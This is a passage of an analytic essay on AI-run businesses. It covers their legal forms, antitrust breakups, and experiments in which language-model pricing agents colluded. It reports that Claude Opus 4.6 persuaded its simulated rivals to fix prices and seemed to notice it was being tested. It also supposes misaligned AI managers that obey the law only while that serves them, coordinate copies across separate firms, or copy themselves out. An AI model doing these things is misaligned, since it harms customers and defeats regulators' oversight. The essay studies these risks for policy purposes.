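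The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in May, soon after the opening, but by November the café had still not made a profit, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). After some pastries went to waste in the summer, its AI manager, Mona, stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and people who came in for lunch left.

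None of these businesses threatens anybody, and for now ordinary competition would be enough to put them out of business. But they are weak evidence about what AI-run firms will be like in a few years. Anthropic did not train a model to run a shop, and Claudius still improved a lot within months. Shops and cafés also depend on physical work that software cannot do, whereas an AI-run software company would not. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in its tests, so with a different model Luna might have been better at retail but treated its employees worse.

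### The legal form of an AI-run firm

Luna, an AI, operates Andon Market but does not own it, although it told Sherwood News that it did both. The shop belongs to a company that Andon Labs owns outright, and the lab is the legal employer of the staff, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna could not legally own a shop. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled the question.

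A company is a legal person, and an AI can control one in practice. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a corporation's directors must be human, but they can still approve whatever an AI proposes.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may not require even that much human involvement. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in an operating agreement. It goes roughly as follows:

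1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person gives the company some money and then resigns as a member.
4. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, make contracts and go to court, and the software directs all of this.

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, which is an obstacle to an AI running one without human members. Bayern has suggested ways around this, such as two companies that own each other. A judge might well refuse to read the statutes so literally, since the legislators who wrote them assumed that people would run the companies. Banks are another obstacle, because they have to identify their customers.

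Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, wanted to prevent algorithms from controlling companies. He warned that such companies would help people escape responsibility and commit crimes, and would weaken democratic control, according to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026). It is hard to deter a company when nobody inside it can go to prison. LoPucki also doubted that individual states would act, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to incorporate. New Jersey welcomed the trusts in the 1890s, which suggests he was right to worry. Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to disclose their owners have partly met LoPucki's concerns, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the main federal disclosure law.

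Closing Bayern's loophole would do little about the firm this history is about, because a misaligned AI would not need a company without members. It could do just as well with an ordinary corporation whose shareholders and directors were content and had stopped asking questions, and banks would be much less alarmed by that arrangement.

State laws against AI personhood do not cover this case either. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but an AI manager does not need legal personhood if the company already has it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 came closer to covering this case because it would have barred AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers, but a human manager could still sign whatever an AI recommended.

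The laws may be sensible for other reasons. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could give AI systems legal personality but should not, because people would use them to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. The argument is a good one for cars, but a rich AI-run firm would have plenty of assets for a court to take, and the difficulty would be finding out which AI was directing them.

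That difficulty is the subject of Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a home assistant that copies itself seventeen times to fix a slow internet connection, consults several other companies' models and ends up breaking into a defence contractor's network. It isn't clear how many AI actors there are in this story, let alone which of them to blame. They therefore propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp:

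- Identifiable people own it, so that somebody can be held responsible when they could have prevented the harm.
- AI systems run it, and it can hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits.
- It acts only through a secure digital certificate. A contract without the certificate does not bind it.
- The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

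The second half of the argument is that an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would guard the A-corp's resources and share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would go broke. The survivors would each pursue fairly consistent goals, and a court could influence them in the usual way, by taking their money when they caused harm.

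The certificate would at least let an antitrust official see which firm had done what. But the proposal relies on penalties that exceed what the A-corp gained from the harmful act, and a misaligned AI might accept a large fine to get something it valued more. The certificate also identifies only the firm, not the AI that manages it. Two A-corps with different owners could have managers with the same goal, so the firms created by a breakup might still act together.

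### Splitting a firm in five

A breakup is supposed to create rivals. The successors to Standard Oil were slow to become rivals because they had the same shareholders, but the shares eventually changed hands. With an AI-run firm, the problem could be harder to resolve, because the same AI might manage all the successors.

Suppose a firm sells a million packets of medicine a month at $100 each. Each packet costs $60 to make, so the firm earns $40 million a month. A court splits it into five equal firms with different owners, which sell the same medicine. If they all keep the old price, each earns $8 million a month. If one firm cuts its price to $99 and the others do not, it takes the whole market and earns $39 million that month. For simplicity, assume that customers buy the same total amount at any price up to $100, and that the first cut starts a price war that wipes out all five firms'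 profits from the next month on.

First give each firm its own human manager. They have not agreed on anything, but each can see that $100 suits them all. Whether a manager sticks to it depends on how far she trusts the other four. If each of them has a probability *p* of cutting in any month, the chance that at least one does is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴,

and if she never cuts first, she can expect to earn $8 million × (1 − *q*)/*q* before the war starts.

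| Chance that each rival cuts in a given month | Expected profit from holding at $100 | Expected profit from cutting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $195 million | $38 million |
| 5% | $35.1 million | $35.3 million |
| 10% | $15.3 million | $31.9 million |

A little distrust is enough to break the truce. Once a seller thinks each rival has a 5% chance of cutting prices, she does slightly better by cutting first, and her rivals can make the same calculation about her. Experiments with people fit this fairly well. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports experiments in which volunteers played competing firms. There was some collusion with two firms and none with four or five.

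Now suppose the same AI model manages all five firms. Each copy works for its own firm and cannot message the others. But each knows that the other four have the same training and see much the same figures, so if it concludes that holding the price at $100 is best, it can expect them to conclude this too. The chance of a surprise cut falls towards zero, which puts the firms at the top of the table or above it. Customers keep paying $100, and the five firms together still earn $40 million a month.

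The copies would not have to behave this way. If the developer had trained the model to undercut competitors at every opportunity, all five firms would do so, and customers would get low prices. Sharing a model makes the firms behave alike, but whether they form a cartel or start a price war depends on the model.

A misaligned AI might not care which firm made the money. If the copies running all five firms wanted to accumulate resources for some purpose of their own, they could have one firm do the research, another build the data centres and a third charge low prices to keep the public happy. The firms would be legally separate, but the AI would control as much as before.

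### Why matching prices may be legal

The Sherman Act's ban on price fixing applies only when firms have made an agreement. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), a case about the regional telephone companies that came out of the Bell breakup. Customers complained that the companies had stayed out of one another's territories when they could have competed. The Court ruled that the complaint failed because firms can knowingly behave alike without having agreed to, and each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory.

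The rule makes sense because a petrol station can see the price across the road, and a judge can hardly order it not to look. But the rule would also protect the five medicine firms, because prosecutors would find no meetings or messages, only five copies of a model that had made the same calculation.

The other American statutes do not clearly fill the gap:

- The FTC can ban "unfair methods of competition", and the words do not mention an agreement. When it tried to use them against four makers of petrol additives with similar pricing practices, a federal appeals court stopped it in 1984, because the firms had adopted the practices independently.
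- Section 2 of the Sherman Act would probably not reach a firm with only a fifth of the market.
- Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. This is the closest existing rule to what a court would need, but an AI that advises five sets of human directors is neither a person nor, on paper, a director.

Shared pricing software has already brought some of these questions to court. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected customers' claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same program. The customers had by then dropped their argument that the hotels had agreed with one another. The Justice Department got further with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because the landlords had been giving the company confidential information about their own buildings. The settlement they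 reached in November 2025 restricts the use of such data. Since January 2026, California law has made it easier to sue over shared pricing algorithms, but a plaintiff must still show an agreement or coercion.

A judge who had already found a violation would have more freedom. The judges in Missouri prohibited Standard's successors from recreating the combination, and a modern decree could prohibit any two successors from using the same AI model. Such a ban would be the software equivalent of an order the Supreme Court considered in *Grinnell*, which barred the company from employing its president.

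An order requiring the five firms to use different models would be hard to enforce. If only four developers sold models good enough for the job, at least two of the firms would have to share one. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a different model, since a developer can retrain a copy slightly or use one model's answers to train another. Even models from separate companies learn from much of the same text, so they might reason alike.

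### Experiments with pricing agents

Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software learns to keep prices high. Their simple programs began with no knowledge of markets and learned by trial and error. The programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. They did so without communicating, by punishing price cuts and then gradually returning to the higher price. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, too many for any real business to run.

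In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced these programs with GPT-4, whose training text had included a good deal about business. Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received recent prices, sales and profits, along with its own earlier notes. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not talk to each other.

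The market was the same kind that Calvano and his colleagues had used. In the standard version, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm *i*'s sales are proportional to

exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25)],

where *p* is a firm's price. A firm therefore loses customers gradually as it charges more, and some of them buy nothing at all. If each firm does the best it can against the other in a single round, both charge about 1.47. If they act as one monopolist they charge about 1.93, and profits are roughly 50% higher.

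The GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small differences in their instructions affected how far above. Agents warned not to undermine profitability charged close to the monopoly price, while agents reminded that lower prices usually win sales charged less. A business owner could have written either set of instructions in good faith. The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

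This experiment is the closest thing to a test of the five medicine firms, because both agents ran on the same model. However, it had only two firms, and people sometimes collude in two-firm markets too. It also left out new competitors, big customers who bargain, and changing products. GPT-4 is very old by 2026 standards, and newer models might be better at colluding or more reluctant to do it.

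Later trials gave the agents more options. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024), agents that could choose among several products tended to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on its own product. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to fix prices. This would be a crime if people did it, and the emails would be strong evidence. The model also seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, so in a real business it might have behaved better, or at least left less evidence.

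In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents also traded real goods, buying and selling employees' belongings without asking anyone to approve a deal. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations might cooperate in something unlawful, such as price fixing, and propose registering every agent to a legal person who answers for it. They are promoting their own registration system, but officials could at least use a register to see when five competitors had the same manager.

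The best evidence from an actual market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. They had to infer adoption from changes in stations' pricing, and the software was not a language model. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial.

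### A firm that stays within the law

Human executives often leave evidence for prosecutors, as Zuckerberg did in his email about buying competitors. A capable AI could read every statute and judgment, predict how a court would view a contract, and avoid contracts that looked risky. It could grow without buying competitors and stay below half of any one market. The Claudius onion incident shows that the models of 2025 were nowhere near this capable. But a language model can learn the law quickly, and legal compliance would be a fairly easy goal to give it.

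If an AI-run firm really does obey the law, Congress could still break it up, because the firm would also obey a new law ordering it to sell half its factories. The worry is a firm that obeys only as long as obeying serves it better than resisting. Nobody can identify such a firm from its record, because until that changes it behaves the same way as a firm that really does obey the law.

This is a reason to act early, while obedience is still the firm's best option. It also means the main contest would come before a law passed. The firm could lawfully lobby, advertise and fund research, and since 2010 the Supreme Court has protected a corporation's right to spend money on elections independently of candidates. An AI running the firm could use the firm's political rights, although it has none of its own.

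The government might also be one of the firm's customers. If the firm ran the tax authority's computers and half the country's hospitals, officials could not simply close it, just as the Supreme Court would not halt the oil trade in 1911. Officials have solved a similar problem with banks. When an American bank fails, federal officials can remove the managers on a Friday and reopen the branches on Monday, so that customers hardly notice.

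Whether this would work on an AI-run firm depends on what the firm sells. A medicine factory could keep running under new managers if somebody still understood the process. If the firm sells the AI's own work, removing the AI ends the service, and officials would need a replacement that was nearly as good. Goldstein and Salib expect competitors to be only a few months behind. If they are right, a government that had kept a second supplier could switch to it.

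### What makes an AI-run firm easier to check

So far an AI looks like a difficult opponent for a regulator. In several ways it would be a much easier one than Rockefeller.

A company's owners can go to court over their shares, as the utility holding companies did for years, but an AI that manages the company has no rights to defend. The directors could replace it without notice or severance pay, and a judge could order them to do so without hearing from it. A law that banned a certain model from management would leave the shareholders with all of their property, which would make it easier to defend than the "death sentence" of 1935. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, goes further for AI systems whose owners nobody can trace. He would give ownership to the first party to access such a system and take custody of it, with a bounty if necessary. This could work well for an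 abandoned newsletter business, but it seems unwise for a capable misaligned AI, because the new owner might not be able to control it.

An AI running a firm also has no vote and probably few supporters. Many American voters were hostile to AI companies in 2026 even though people ran them, and a politician who moved against an AI-run firm would face no opposition from the AI's family or home town, because it has neither. This might change, since Alexander and her colleagues expect that people will become attached to AI companions and want to leave them money. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and workers might well support an AI manager like that against a human replacement. Shareholders would also support the AI if it had made them rich.

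An AI-run firm needs people to sign things. Corporations have human directors, and the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts. A wilfully false certificate carries up to 20 years in prison. These people can refuse, resign or talk to prosecutors. Officials can also take legal action against the company behind an AI without deciding what the AI is. According to Blycha and colleagues, California did this on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that allegedly involved the company's agents. But signatories are a check only if they understand what they are signing, and a firm could look for people who would sign anyway.

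An AI running a firm needs buildings and electricity, which officials can find and cut off. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy that escaped this way would be dangerous, but it could not take the factories, medicine licences or contracts, where most of the firm's lawful power lies.

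Finally, officials could examine the manager itself. A regulator could put a copy of a firm's AI into a simulated market, or five copies into five simulated firms, see what it did when a competitor cut prices, and learn in an afternoon what would take years of litigation to discover about a human manager. Andon Labs did something similar with Luna. It had complete logs of the conversations that led to the dismissal, and it replayed the situation with seven leading AI models to see what they would do. A regulator's test would be less reliable if the model recognised it as a test, as Opus 4.6 seemed to in the vending simulation, but it would still provide more evidence of the manager's intentions than the judges had of Rockefeller's in 1911.

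These advantages are greatest while the firm is small. An AI that runs one shop depends on people for almost everything, but people would have fewer chances to refuse a firm that owned robots and power stations and had friendly legislators.

### Findings that would favour each view

Experiments could settle some of this before an AI-run giant appears. A drill would strongly support the view that the state would prevail if officials replaced a working company's AI manager with people or another model at short notice and the company kept serving its customers. Evidence that human signatories at AI-managed companies refuse bad instructions fairly often would also support that view.

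The too-late view would be stronger if those drills failed, particularly if the staff no longer knew how to do the work. Evidence that models behave well in tests but differently in real businesses would also support it, as would rapid improvement in AI-run businesses. Andon Market's losses are reassuring, but a version of it that lost money one year and expanded across the country the next would leave legislators very little time to act.

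The main test of the no-response view is how legislators treat the first AI-run firms that make a lot of money. If legislators exempted these firms from the rules on directors, or came to depend on their taxes and donations, the lack of a vote would not have mattered much. Voter hostility would be evidence against this view only if it lasted after the firms had become useful to voters.

The markets-first view holds only if AI-run firms compete. A good test would repeat the pricing experiments with five firms and current models, first with the same model running every firm and then with a different developer's model running each. If prices fell to the competitive level in both cases, a breakup could work much as it does with human managers, and might not be necessary. If prices fell only when the models differed, a court would have to make the new firms use different developers' models as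 well as have different owners. If prices stayed high in both cases, breaking up an AI-run firm would do little for its customers, and officials would need some other way to limit what it could do with the money it made.
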